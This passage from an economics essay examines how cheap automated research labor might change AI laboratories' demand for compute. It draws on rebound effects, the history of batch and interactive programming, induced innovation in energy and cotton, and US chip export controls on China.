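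s^η × (1/s) = s^(η − 1)

It rises if η is above one and falls if η is below one.

A rule that goes back to Alfred Marshall and John Hicks connects η to the elasticity of substitution:

η = (1 − share) × σ + share × e

"Share" is compute's share of the cost of research, and e is the demand elasticity for research output, the percentage increase in findings the laboratory wants when a finding becomes one percent cheaper. The first term is substitution. When experiments get cheaper, the laboratory uses more of them for each hour of labor, and σ determines how many more. The second term is growth in research. A one percent fall in the cost of experiments lowers the cost of a finding by "share" percent, so the laboratory produces share × e percent more findings. The rule assumes that the laboratory can get more labor and chips at constant prices.

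The table applies the rule to a method that doubles the productivity of compute, with σ = 0.7 and compute at 60 percent of costs. Without rebound, compute use would fall by 50 percent.

| e | η | Change in compute use | Part of the expected saving lost to rebound | Change in research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | −25% | 49% | +23% |
| 1 | 0.88 | −8% | 84% | +52% |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | +13% | 127% | +87% |

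These figures are based on a constant compute share of costs. That share would actually fall from 60 to about 55 percent, which changes the last row slightly, to 12 percent more compute and 82 percent more research.

The middle row describes a laboratory with a fixed research budget. It does more research but puts part of the savings into labor, so its compute use falls a little. In this example, compute use rises only if e is above 1.2. That is plausible for a company with a long list of untested ideas and close competitors, but less so where most new findings would repeat old ones.

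If research methods adapt to cheap labor and σ rises toward 1, the threshold for e falls from 1.2 toward 1. So the same flexibility that lets a laboratory replace compute with labor also leads it to run more experiments when they get cheaper.

Cheaper labor can increase the demand for compute even if methods don't change. If labor became ten times cheaper, the laboratory in the table would want 14 percent less experimental compute at e = 0.5 but 81 percent more at e = 1.5. In both cases the laboratory replaces some experiments with labor, but findings also become cheaper, so it wants more of them. The second effect is larger whenever e is greater than σ.

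### How large rebounds usually are

Economists have studied the rebound effect most in energy, where direct rebounds are usually well below 100 percent. For household heating and car travel, CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate economics, gives best guesses of 10 to 30 percent. *The rebound effect in road transport* combines 1,138 estimates from 76 studies and finds an average of 12 percent in the short run and 32 percent in the long run.

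Those figures cover only the activity that became cheaper. Drivers who save on fuel may spend the money on other things that take energy to make, and lower demand for fuel reduces its price for everyone else. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that try to include these effects. The average rebound was 58 percent in 21 studies that simulated whole economies and 71 percent in 12 studies that used other methods. Individual estimates varied greatly, and they were higher where the models let producers substitute energy for other inputs more easily, as the Marshall–Hicks rule implies.

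The rebound also depends on demand for the final product. Two of the simulations that Brockway and colleagues compare put it at about 30 percent for the United Kingdom but above 100 percent for Scotland. Most of the difference comes from exports. Scotland sells a lot of its electricity to England and Wales, so it finds many more buyers when it can produce more cheaply. An AI company that sells to the whole world may be more like Scotland, with a high e, than like a household that only needs warm rooms.

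Economists still disagree about the size of the total rebound. Stern (2020) finds some evidence that the economy-wide rebound is large, but no definitive estimate. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner find little support for backfire in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, and in a post for the environmental group EDF they put a plausible upper bound on the rebound at about 60 percent. They also say that the rebound from induced innovation is poorly understood. It could be large in AI research, because cheaper experiments help researchers find further improvements.

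### A laboratory with a fixed number of chips

Over a few months a laboratory can't get many more chips, so its total compute use can't rise much. Strong demand for experiments instead raises the shadow price of a chip-hour, which is the most the laboratory would pay for one more. If labor is still available at the same wage, the shadow price changes by a factor of s^((η − 1)/η). After a doubling of compute productivity, the laboratory in the table would pay 11 percent more for an additional chip-hour at e = 1.5 and 39 percent less at e = 0.5.

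The laboratory can use the saved chip-hours to run more experiments. In the earlier benchmark example, pairing cut the number of runs from 88 to 18. A laboratory that paired its runs but still ran all 88 could detect gains of about 0.13 points instead of 0.3.

When experiments become more productive, a laboratory may also move chips from experiments to AI researchers. If experimental productivity doubled, a fully automated laboratory with σ = 0.7 and an even split of chips between the two would move about 5 percent of its chips to AI researchers. Its research would speed up by 39 percent, and it would still use all its chips.

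The third use is larger runs, which can cancel out the compute saved per finding. Suppose a laboratory uses 900 of its 1,000 chips for experiments and 100 to train its final model, and an experiment is informative only if its size stays in proportion to that model. A new method then halves the compute needed for each experiment.

| Use of the saving | Chips for experiments | Chips for the final model | Number of experiments | Compute per experiment |
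|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experiments | 900 | 100 | doubles | −50% |
| A larger model, same number of experiments | 818 | 182 | unchanged | −9% |
| A model twice as large in compute | 800 | 200 | −11% | unchanged |

In the last row, the ratio of each experiment's compute to the final model's compute halves, but the final model's compute doubles, so each experiment uses as much compute as it did at the start.

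A laboratory that keeps buying chips can repeatedly offset the saving by running larger experiments. If the compute each experiment needs grows fourfold a year, as the compute for training notable models did, a method that cuts it tenfold will be offset in about 20 months, and compute per finding will be back at its earlier level. Anyone who tracked only compute per finding might conclude that research methods had not improved over that period. To see the improvement, they would have to compare experiments for models of the same size.

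Research can speed up greatly even when the rebound is large. In the first table, research output grows most in the row where compute use rises. Rebounds worry energy economists because many efficiency policies are meant to reduce fuel use, although even there EDF considers the rebound very likely to leave people better off. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, by contrast, wants findings and gains nothing from leaving chips idle. It chooses between more findings about today's models and the same number about larger models based on what it expects to earn from each.

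### Spending on compute since DeepSeek

The same question came up publicly in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3, which performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B after training with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Some commentators predicted that AI companies would spend less on chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox.

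Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with his reasoning. It pointed out that energy rebounds are usually too small to raise total use. Better fuel economy, for example, has mostly just lowered drivers' costs, although more efficient use of water has often increased consumption. It argued that the outcome for AI depends on whether AI substitutes for or complements the other things people buy. If it is a substitute, cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending.

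Epoch AI gave two reasons to expect more spending on compute. The first is the performance effect: a better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile because the same compute produces a more capable model. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main innovations to have this effect because they would probably work at very large scale. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, mostly helps other developers match existing models. The second reason is substitution, in which companies use AI for work they used to pay people to do as it gets cheaper and better. Spending on computing hardware is about 0.6 percent of American GDP and wages are about 60 percent, so Epoch AI reasoned that if AI could do all human work, compute spending could grow about a hundredfold relative to the economy.

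As evidence, it noted that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold over the deep learning era, while algorithms rapidly became more efficient. This disproves the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase, for the same reason that Scottish iron doesn't prove Jevons right. Chips also improved over those years, companies found new products to sell, and investors became more willing to pay for large models. Some of these changes would have increased spending even if algorithms hadn't improved.

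The history of computing shows that the way demand responds to falling costs can change. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of American GDP in 2000, but that share then declined even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests this happened because people already had most of the computers they wanted, and accepts that the same could happen to AI if models never advanced beyond chatbots.

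Its argument is mainly about compute-saving algorithms, and the performance effect is less direct for compute-saving research methods. A way to test ideas with less compute makes a large training run more valuable only if researchers use it to find better algorithms, or if it makes them more confident that the run will succeed.

Compute spending has grown quickly since the DeepSeek release. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is roughly seven times what Epoch AI's estimates imply it spent in 2024, so the commentators who expected AI companies to buy fewer chips were wrong about OpenAI. But the total includes chips that serve a growing number of customers, so we can't tell from it how much more OpenAI spends on experiments, or how much less it would have spent if its algorithms had not improved.

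## How programmers worked when machine time cost more than their own

From the early 1950s to about 1970, an hour on a large computer cost many times as much as an hour of a person's work, so programmers used a lot of labor to save machine time. Automated researchers may bring similar relative prices to AI laboratories.

### What an hour cost

Many computer centers rented their machines. A 1961 survey of American computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories listed one large system at $34,190 a month for a single shift. The same survey put the average IBM 709 system at $55,200 a month, as quoted by Brent Hilpert (2010) on a mailing list about old computers. If that rent covered one eight-hour shift each working day, or about 176 hours a month, an hour on a 709 cost about $314.

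Business Automation's *EDP Salary Study-1969* (1969) found that managers in charge of all data processing at a site earned an average of $303 a week, or $7.58 an hour. An hour on the 709 therefore cost as much as 41 hours of a manager's time. Programmers earned less than their managers, and pay was lower in 1961 than in 1969, so the ratio of machine rent to programmers' wages was probably higher. But if offices and benefits doubled the cost of labor, or the rent covered two shifts, the ratio would fall by half.

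Labor was still a large part of the bill because many people shared each machine. John Backus led the IBM team that created FORTRAN, one of the first widely used programming languages. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalled that in 1954 a computer center's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer. BRL's figures are consistent with this. Sites with the $34,190 system had between four and more than 30 programmers, and 30 people at $303 a week would have cost about $39,000 a month.

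### How labor saved machine time

Programmers wrote their code by hand on printed coding forms, and somebody then punched it onto cards, all without using the computer. In the AFIPS (1968) conference proceedings, Harold Sackman of the System Development Corporation reviewed early experiments, including Lyle Smith's study of 127 students. With ordinary service, the students spent an average of 405 minutes preparing a program and 108 minutes punching it. Each run then took an average of about 11 seconds of computer time.

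Before handing in the cards, a careful programmer desk-checked the program by reading through the code for mistakes. Programmers could also simulate the program by hand, writing down the value of each variable and changing it as the machine would. At the 709's price, an hour of checking paid for itself if it saved a minute and a half of machine time. Backus estimated that debugging took between a quarter and half of a computer's time in 1954. The experiments of the 1960s mostly recorded total working hours, so they don't show how much desk checking saved by itself.

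Programmers also worked hard to make their code fast. They wrote in machine language or in assembly language, which gives short names to the machine's own instructions. According to Backus (1976) in *Programming in America*, they had to use every trick they knew to make a program fast enough to justify the cost of running it. Early "automatic programming" systems offered simpler instructions, but their programs took five to ten times as long to run as hand-coded ones.

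Batch processing saved machine time by making people wait. Operators collected jobs and ran them one after another, so the computer no longer sat idle while a programmer loaded cards or thought about an error. In 1956 General Motors and North American Aviation introduced a batch system that ran about ten times as many jobs an hour. But when MIT compared batch service with interactive use in the 1960s, batch results took about six hours during the day and ten overnight, so a programmer could expect one or two runs a day. Some people got far less, such as the programmer Gerald Weinberg, who had to argue with IBM managers for weeks before his class of 20 could run one program, once, on a 709.

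### The cost argument for FORTRAN

Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953, partly to reduce costs. If programmers cost as much as the machine, and debugging took half of the machine's time, then programming and debugging together made up three quarters of a center's costs, and that share would grow as computers got cheaper.

Backus's team worried that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. By Backus's figures, half-speed programs would still have saved money. He reported in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that FORTRAN had cut the cost of programming and debugging by about four to one. The table applies that cut to a center that previously spent $100, including $75 on programming and debugging.

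| Method | Programming and debugging | Running finished programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by hand | $75 | $25 | $100 |
| FORTRAN, same speed | $19 | $25 | $44 |
| FORTRAN, half the speed | $19 | $50 | $69 |
| FORTRAN, one fifth of the speed | $19 | $125 | $144 |

By this reckoning, a compiler (a program that translates a language like FORTRAN into machine instructions) was worth using unless its programs ran more than 3.25 times as slowly as hand-written ones. But the reckoning uses averages. A program that ran every day for years cost far more to run than to write, so running it at half speed would have been expensive. A center whose machine was busy around the clock might not have had the extra hours that slower programs needed.

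IBM's next scientific computer, the 704, exposed waste that earlier systems had hidden. Those systems spent most of their time on slow arithmetic routines, so waste elsewhere in the code was hard to notice, but the 704 did this arithmetic in hardware about ten times as fast. The FORTRAN team therefore put most of its effort into making the compiler produce efficient code, and predicted that the compiler would use long, complicated techniques that no human programmer would have time for. Programmers had been saving machine time by optimizing code by hand, and the compiler automated much of that work.

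### Batch work against interactive use

Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one computer at once, each from their own terminal. Critics objected that the machine wasted time switching between users and that easy access made programmers careless. Supporters answered that time-sharing saved enough working time to cover the cost.

*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) described two of the first controlled tests. In one, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each debugged two programs, one that solved typed equations and one that found the path through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program interactively and the other under simulated batch conditions, in which results came back after two hours. The equation program took an average of 34.5 hours to debug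 interactively and 50.2 hours in batch. The maze program took an average of 4.0 hours interactively and 12.3 in batch. Interactive users took more processor time on both programs, 1,266 seconds instead of 907 for the equations and 229 instead of 191 for the maze.

The other test gave nine trainees a sorting problem and a puzzle. In the batch version, they had to leave the system after each attempt and wait for a free terminal, usually for minutes. Interactive users needed less of their own time and less processor time. For the sorting problem, they took 0.7 hours and 11 seconds of processor time, while batch users took 4.7 hours and 109 seconds. Sackman and colleagues suggested that uninterrupted work saved people from having to remember where they had left off. But the trainees used a language designed for interactive work, which probably put the batch group at a disadvantage.

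Sackman's review for AFIPS compares these tests with three others, by Gold, by Smith, and by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig. The table leaves out Smith's test, which compared slow and fast batch service.

| Experiment | Participants | Working hours, interactive | Working hours, batch | Machine minutes, interactive | Machine minutes, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erikson | 9 trainees | 5.0 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
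| Grant and Sackman | 12 experienced programmers | 19.3 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| Gold | 60 students | 15.5 | 19.3 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig | 4 students | 95 | 46 | 92 | 101 |

Gold's students all had to find profitable decision rules for a builder in a simulated construction market. Those who worked interactively spent 3.8 fewer hours and used 5.9 more minutes of machine time than the others. The two ways of working would therefore cost the same if an hour of machine time cost about 39 times as much as an hour of a student's time. That is close to the ratio for the 709, and Gold found no appreciable difference in total cost. The match is partly coincidence, because he used a newer machine and editing on the time-sharing system added to its machine time.

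For the experienced programmers, batch would have become cheaper only once machine time cost about 215 times as much as labor. This figure is much less reliable, because the recorded hours included the two-hour waits, when the programmers may not have been working, and the difference in processor time was not statistically significant. The difference in hours was significant only after the experimenters adjusted for coding skill. The slowest programmer took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the equation program, so with only 12 people the averages depend heavily on who used which system. The computer scientist Butler Lampson complained in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* that Grant and Sackman had not considered what their numbers meant.

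In the study by Schatzoff and colleagues, interactive use doubled the working time and raised the total cost by almost half. The students knew batch systems and kept their batch habits at the terminal. The result may therefore show what happens when people get a new mix of inputs but keep their old methods, which is what the short-run elasticity measures.

Smith's results cast some doubt on the idea that scarce machine time makes people check more carefully. When he cut the wait for results from hours to minutes, students used about 1.6 times as much machine time in total. But judging by preparation time, they were no less careful. They spent 440 minutes on the first version of their programs, compared with 405 minutes for students who had to wait hours. Smith reported no tests of statistical significance.

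### The reversal

By 1966 Sackman and colleagues expected the human costs of programming to greatly exceed the cost of hardware. The best-known account of the change is a chart that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1973, based on work for the US Air Force. It shows software rising from less than 20 percent of computing costs in 1955 to a projected 90 percent in 1985. The 1955 figure is hard to reconcile with Backus, who thought labor already made up at least half of costs in 1954. The Air Force may have spent unusually large amounts on equipment.

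If software costs were mostly labor, either starting point suggests that labor and machine time were complements, because labor's share rose as machine time got cheaper. The cost of computation fell a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, an average of about 800,000-fold every 30 years. For a fall of that size to raise labor's share from 20 to 90 percent, σ would have to be 0.74, or 0.84 starting from Backus's 50 percent. These estimates are crude because the last 12 years of Boehm's chart were a forecast, much of the hardware spending paid for running finished programs, and new technology may have shifted the balance in ways unrelated to price.

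Some working methods changed quickly. A year and a half after FORTRAN came into use, Backus estimated that it produced more than half of the instructions written for some sixty 704 installations. A programmer could test FORTRAN by compiling one program and timing the result. But some held out, including Jan Lee, who chaired the session where Backus presented his history and admitted in the *Transcript of Presentation* that he was still resisting FORTRAN in 1959.

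Interactive computing spread more slowly because it needed new hardware and software. Engineers had worked out its basic techniques in the 1950s for use in air defense, but batch processing was still the normal way to process data in 1968. Software engineering practice changed even more slowly. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, judged that practitioners ignored the lessons of recent years about half the time. He blamed, among other things, poor training, resistance to disciplined methods and the speed of technical change.

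### What reasoning could replace

Programmers replaced machine time with their own labor, but mostly in work where reasoning could give the same answer as running the program. A programmer who has traced a sorting loop a few times can often prove from the code that it will sort any list. But tracing the first few steps of a training run doesn't show what the model will be able to do after a million more, and working through every step by hand would take at least as much arithmetic as the run.

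Desk checking would still catch bugs in training code, but the gain may be smaller than it was in 1954. At Kyutai, about 14 percent of compute went to debugging and failed runs, so even perfect checking could have saved no more than that. Much of the rest went to questions that nobody knew how to answer without an experiment. Saving compute there depends more on experiments that use less compute, such as small proxy runs and paired comparisons, than on careful reading.

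Of the tasks in the five experiments, Gold's was the most like research, because his students had to discover which rules worked in a simulated market. The batch group thought for longer and used much less machine time, but earned 13 percent less profit ($1,215 compared with $1,404) and understood the problem less well. Gold adds in *Time-sharing and batch-processing* that the interactive group would probably have had much lower costs if it had stopped once it matched the batch group's performance. Labor replaced some machine time even in this task, but the extra hours of thought did not fully make up for having less of it. The long waits between runs may also have hurt the batch group, and Gold's comparison can't separate the effect of the waits from the effect of less machine time.

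## How fast innovation has followed input prices in other industries

The best evidence on how quickly inventors respond to prices comes from energy. American electricity and natural gas prices, relative to those of other industrial inputs, were lowest in the early 1970s and rose sharply after the oil embargo of 1973–74 and later shocks. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) puts their mid-1980s peaks at about 35 percent above the low point for electricity and 85 percent for gas. A hundredfold fall in the price of research labor would be a far larger change, so the energy shocks are a better guide to how long a response takes than to how large it would be in an AI laboratory.

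### Energy prices and patents

Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, collected American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 energy technologies, such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. He sorted them by application date, which follows research activity closely, and measured them as a share of all patents so that a change in patent law would not look like a change in energy research. Inventors reacted quickly to energy prices. They applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

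His later estimate, for 11 technologies, is that a 1 percent rise in energy prices eventually raises patenting by 0.354 percent. A doubling of prices would therefore bring about 28 percent more patents. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, explains the delay by how inventors form expectations. They judge future prices by a weighted average of past ones, in which each year counts 0.829 times as much as the year after it. After n years of a higher price, the share of the full response that has taken place is

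1 − 0.829^n

That is 17 percent after one year, 61 percent after five and 85 percent after ten. Half the response takes 3.7 years. (Popp gives 3.71 years as the mean lag and 4.86 as the median, but his weights imply that the two labels are the wrong way round.)

Patenting in most of the energy technologies Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. He attributes the early decline to the best ideas running out, and he found that newer energy patents were less likely to be cited by later ones. His estimate of how patenting responds to prices depends heavily on accounting for the knowledge available to inventors. When he replaced his measure of that knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy research.

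Ley, Stucki and Woerter used patents from 18 industrial countries over 30 years and found that energy prices that were 10 percent higher over the previous five years led to 3.4 percent more green inventions, almost exactly what Popp's figure implies. The evidence that regulation spurs innovation is weaker. Popp reports that Jaffe and Palmer found that American industries that spent 10 percent more on controlling pollution did only 1.5 percent more research on it, with no detectable effect on patents.

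Firms can patent more without using less energy. In 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp estimated that new inventions accounted for about a third of the short-run fall in energy use after a price rise, and substitution with existing technology accounted for the rest. Popp (1998) simulated a 10 percent energy tax in *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption* and found that invention saved much more energy than substitution in the long run, because each year's inventions add to those of earlier years.

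Energy use is also slow to respond to prices because equipment lasts. Casey (2019) argues, citing work by Hassler and others, that the standard way of modeling energy conflicts with short-run American data. His alternative is a "putty-clay" model, in which designers can choose how much energy a machine will need, but nobody can change it once the machine is built. If firms replace a tenth of their machines each year, and the new ones need half as much energy, total energy use falls by only 5 percent in the first year and 20 percent after five years, although it eventually falls by half. An economist with only one year of data would conclude that firms can hardly substitute other inputs for energy.

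American energy use per dollar of output fell steadily from 1970, and fastest before 1986, according to *Explaining Long Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy*. The theory of induced technical change predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence by itself, since other changes in the economy could have caused it.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, compared car makers' patents across 80 countries. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Research was also path-dependent, shaped by a firm's own earlier patents and those of other inventors, so the same prices led to different research in different firms.

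### Choosing a known design and inventing a new one

A manufacturer can respond to expensive energy by selling more of the efficient models it already knows how to make, or by inventing better ones. To separate these responses, Newell and colleagues collected data on 1,425 air conditioners and gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogs published between 1958 and 1993. For each type of appliance, they estimated how much more a model cost if it used less energy but did the same job. In 1975, a 10 percent cut in energy use raised the cost of a room air conditioner by 4 percent, a central air conditioner by 12 percent and a gas water heater by 40 percent.

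Invention can make all models of an appliance cheaper to build, or it can reduce the extra cost of an efficient one. Newell and colleagues found no sign that energy prices affected the first kind of progress. For air conditioners, they found that the extra cost of saving energy fell by about a tenth when electricity became 10 percent more expensive. Water heater technology did not respond to gas prices.

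Yet higher energy prices explain 46 percent of the improvement in water heaters after 1973, compared with 28 percent for room air conditioners and 27 percent for central ones. Since prices had no measurable effect on the technology of water heaters, the gain they explain must have come mainly from choosing differently among known designs. Water heaters improved by only 11 percent over 20 years because saving energy in them was so expensive, so the 46 percent is a large share of a small improvement.

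The range of models on sale took one to five years to respond to prices, depending on the appliance. The study can't show whether invention responded more slowly, because it assumed that prices affect technology after three years. It based that assumption on how long manufacturers took to redesign a product.

Much of the progress was unrelated to prices. In central air conditioners, 62 percent of the improvement would have happened regardless of prices. Likewise, if an AI laboratory's experiments became more efficient after labor got cheap, the laboratory could not assume that cheap labor was the reason.

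Cheap AI labor could speed up the adoption of known methods more than the energy studies suggest. Popp mentions a study of American home building in which higher energy prices led to more insulation, but installation costs had a larger effect. Higher energy prices don't make insulation cheaper to install, whereas cheaper AI labor also lowers the cost of switching to a new research method.

### Cotton during the American Civil War

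In 1860 British cotton mills got 77 percent of their raw cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. Output in the British industry fell by as much as half. Mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare for spinning.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used patents to track what inventors did during and after the U.S. Civil War. Patents rose sharply for three kinds of machine that dealt with the problems of Indian cotton: gins, which remove the seeds, and the machines that open and clean the fibers. Inventors made simple improvements in the first year and more advanced machines later. Patenting peaked three years into the war and stayed high for a year or two after it ended. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin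 designs in four years. Between 1862 and 1868, the amount of Indian cotton wasted in production fell by 19 to 30 percent.

This is stronger causal evidence than the energy studies offer, because the shock was sudden, came from outside the industry, and met with almost no government intervention. But it tests a different part of the theory, because American and Indian cotton are substitutes. One earlier study put their elasticity of substitution at 1.96, and Hanlon's own imprecise estimates put it above 5.5. With substitutes like these, the market-size effect should dominate, and inventors did improve the use of the input that had become relatively abundant. If labor and compute are complements, the theory predicts that inventors will instead improve the use of whichever is relatively scarce.

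Cotton prices also showed signs of strong bias, in which an abundant input gets more expensive. Indian cotton became much cheaper relative to American cotton early in the war, but its relative price recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its prewar level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to attract many inventors, and their relative prices stayed low. The comparison supports Hanlon's explanation. However, the recovery began well before patenting peaked, so if he is right, the early, simple improvements must have caused much of it.

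The table collects the main results.

| Study | Change in prices or supply | Evidence | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popp | Energy prices from 1970 | US patents in 11 energy technologies | 3.4% more patents if energy costs 10% more | Half the response within 3.7 years |
| Ley and colleagues | Energy prices over 30 years | Patents in 18 countries | 3.4% more green inventions if energy costs 10% more | Larger effect at longer lags |
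| Newell and colleagues | Energy prices after 1973 | 1,425 appliance models | 27–46% of the gain in energy efficiency | One to five years for the models on sale |
| Aghion and colleagues | Fuel prices, including tax | Car makers' patents in 80 countries | More clean patents, fewer dirty ones | Depends on each firm's past research |
| Hanlon | Loss of American cotton, 1861–65 | British patents, prices and waste | 19–30% less waste from Indian cotton | Patents peaked after three years |

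Most of this evidence concerns energy and materials. Hémous and Olsen call the evidence that technology responds to incentives "overwhelming" for the environment but only "emerging" for labor.

### A long-run elasticity well below one

These studies show that inventors respond to prices, but not that they respond enough to bring σ close to one in the long run, as Jones expects. Chirinko and Mallick (2014) found a σ much lower than one for labor and capital in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*.

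Chirinko and Mallick used data on American industries and assumed that firms maximize profit. Under that assumption, if capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to a firm's product and the firm eventually uses 4 percent more capital per unit of output, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is about 0.4. Because firms don't react fully to price changes that soon reverse, Chirinko and Mallick filtered the data to keep only cycles of eight years or longer. They then compared how capital use and the relative price of capital changed across industries.

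Their preferred estimate of σ is 0.40. When they put faster movements back into the data, the estimate fell to between 0.12 and 0.24. Substitution is thus easier in the long run, consistent with the Le Chatelier principle, but labor and capital remain strong complements. When they let σ differ between industries, the average was higher but still well below one.

An elasticity of 0.40 would severely limit how far labor could substitute for compute in AI research. With equal weights on labor and compute, and compute held fixed, unlimited labor could raise research effort only 1.6-fold. The estimate is also below 0.5, the long-run minimum in Acemoglu's simplest model, so a version in which improvements get harder to find would fit it better.

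The estimate probably leaves out some induced innovation, for two reasons. Chirinko and Mallick remove changes that affect all industries in the same year, so they don't count a new method that spreads through the whole economy at once. Eight years is also fairly short, because the price of capital is high for only about four years of an eight-year cycle, and on Popp's estimate only about half of the inventors' response happens in that time. The result is good evidence against σ reaching one within a decade in ordinary industries, but weaker evidence against Jones, whose argument is about steady growth over a century or more.

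The appliance data suggest the opposite. By the Marshall–Hicks rule, if people want a fixed amount of cooling, a 1 percent rise in energy prices should reduce an air conditioner's energy use by σ times the non-energy share of its lifetime cost. Newell and colleagues calculated this response for a σ of one and found that manufacturers' actual response was 1.2 times as large for room air conditioners, 1.4 times for central ones and 0.6 times for water heaters. For the two products that had energy labels, the figures cover the period after the labels appeared. These ratios are rough estimates of σ between an appliance's purchase cost and the energy it uses. The margins of error are wide, and all three estimates are consistent with a value of one.

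An engineer designing an air conditioner can save energy by using a larger or better component, and knows from physics roughly how much each will save, while a factory manager with too few workers may have no similar way to save labor. The elasticity for AI research depends on which case the research resembles more, and we can't determine that from evidence on other industries.

### Which delays AI researchers could shorten

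Several things have to happen before innovation changes how much of an input an industry uses. Somebody has to notice that the input's price has changed and expect the change to last. Inventors then have to find a better method, manufacturers have to build the equipment, and users have to adopt it.

The first stage can be slow. Room air conditioners had to carry energy labels from May 1980. Before then, the models on sale hardly responded to electricity prices. Afterwards, they responded about as much as would be expected if buyers were minimizing their costs. Labels may not be the whole explanation, because central air conditioners responded strongly without them. An AI laboratory, however, can measure daily how long jobs wait for chips and what its AI researchers cost, so it should notice a change in relative prices almost at once.

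The people who choose the methods must gain something by responding to a price change, as well as notice it. Popp gives an example from American coal plants. Until 1990, most new plants had to remove 90 percent of the sulfur from their smoke, and nobody gained by removing more. Inventors made the equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur. After a new law let plants trade pollution permits, inventors made equipment that removed more. A research team that loses any chips it doesn't use has similarly little reason to save them, whether its members are people or AI systems.

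Thinking faster also doesn't reveal whether a shortage will last. In Popp's model, this doubt accounts for the delay of several years. A laboratory that expects a large delivery of chips in six months might reasonably decide not to reorganize its research around scarce compute. AI researchers could help it decide faster, but it would still be guessing about chip factories and power supplies.

Research is the stage that AI could shorten most. In the 19th century, textile inventors typically responded to a change in the market within one to three years. Eli Whitney invented, patented and sold his cotton gin within two years of first visiting a Southern plantation. Today, the number of specialists can limit how fast inventors respond. *Induced innovation, inventors and the energy transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) examines responses to natural gas prices and finds that most of the additional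 clean patents came from people who already worked on clean technology, while few inventors moved over from fossil fuels. A laboratory can assign any number of AI systems to research a new subject on the same day, if their training has prepared them for it. But the easy discoveries would still run out, probably sooner.

Software's clearest advantage is that it usually needs no new equipment. Redesigning a single appliance to save energy and preparing the factory to make it took one and a half to two years, and a whole cycle of new models took three years or more. British mills had to rebuild their preparation rooms to use Indian cotton, and most of the new gins had to be installed where the cotton grew. A new way to choose experiments needs no factory, and copying it costs almost nothing. Even if AI didn't speed up research, removing those one and a half to two years from a three-year cycle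 would cut it by half or more. Methods that need new kinds of chips are the exception.

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. Popp describes two explanations. In one, people adopt late because they haven't heard of the new method or don't know how well it works. In the other, they know about it, but it isn't yet worth the cost to them. Better information would shorten the first kind of delay within a laboratory, where one manager can change the code that everybody uses. The second kind would remain for projects where a large run is still more informative than a small one. Secrecy could slow adoption between laboratories, because a laboratory can keep its research methods to itself, whereas patents are public once granted.

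Testing may be slower in AI research than it was in the cotton mills. A mill owner could weigh the waste from a new carding machine soon after installing it, whereas a laboratory may have to wait for large runs to finish. If the laboratory needed three runs as long as Olmo 3's 56 days, each designed using the results of the previous one, the test would take five and a half months. That is much faster than energy inventors responded in the 1970s, but much slower than the "days or weeks" that Forethought suggests.

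## What chip export controls did to Chinese AI research

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing AI research has had to a compute price shock. Like the blockade that cut off cotton supplies to British mills, they came from outside the industry, and they affected laboratories that build the same kinds of models as their American competitors. If scarce compute makes researchers look for ways to save it, the effect should be easiest to see in Chinese laboratories.

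### The rules and the ways around them

The US Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded to each round with weaker chips for China. Its chips for China after the first round included the H800, which matched Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, in arithmetic speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Nvidia responded to the second round with the H20, which went on sale in 2024. The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

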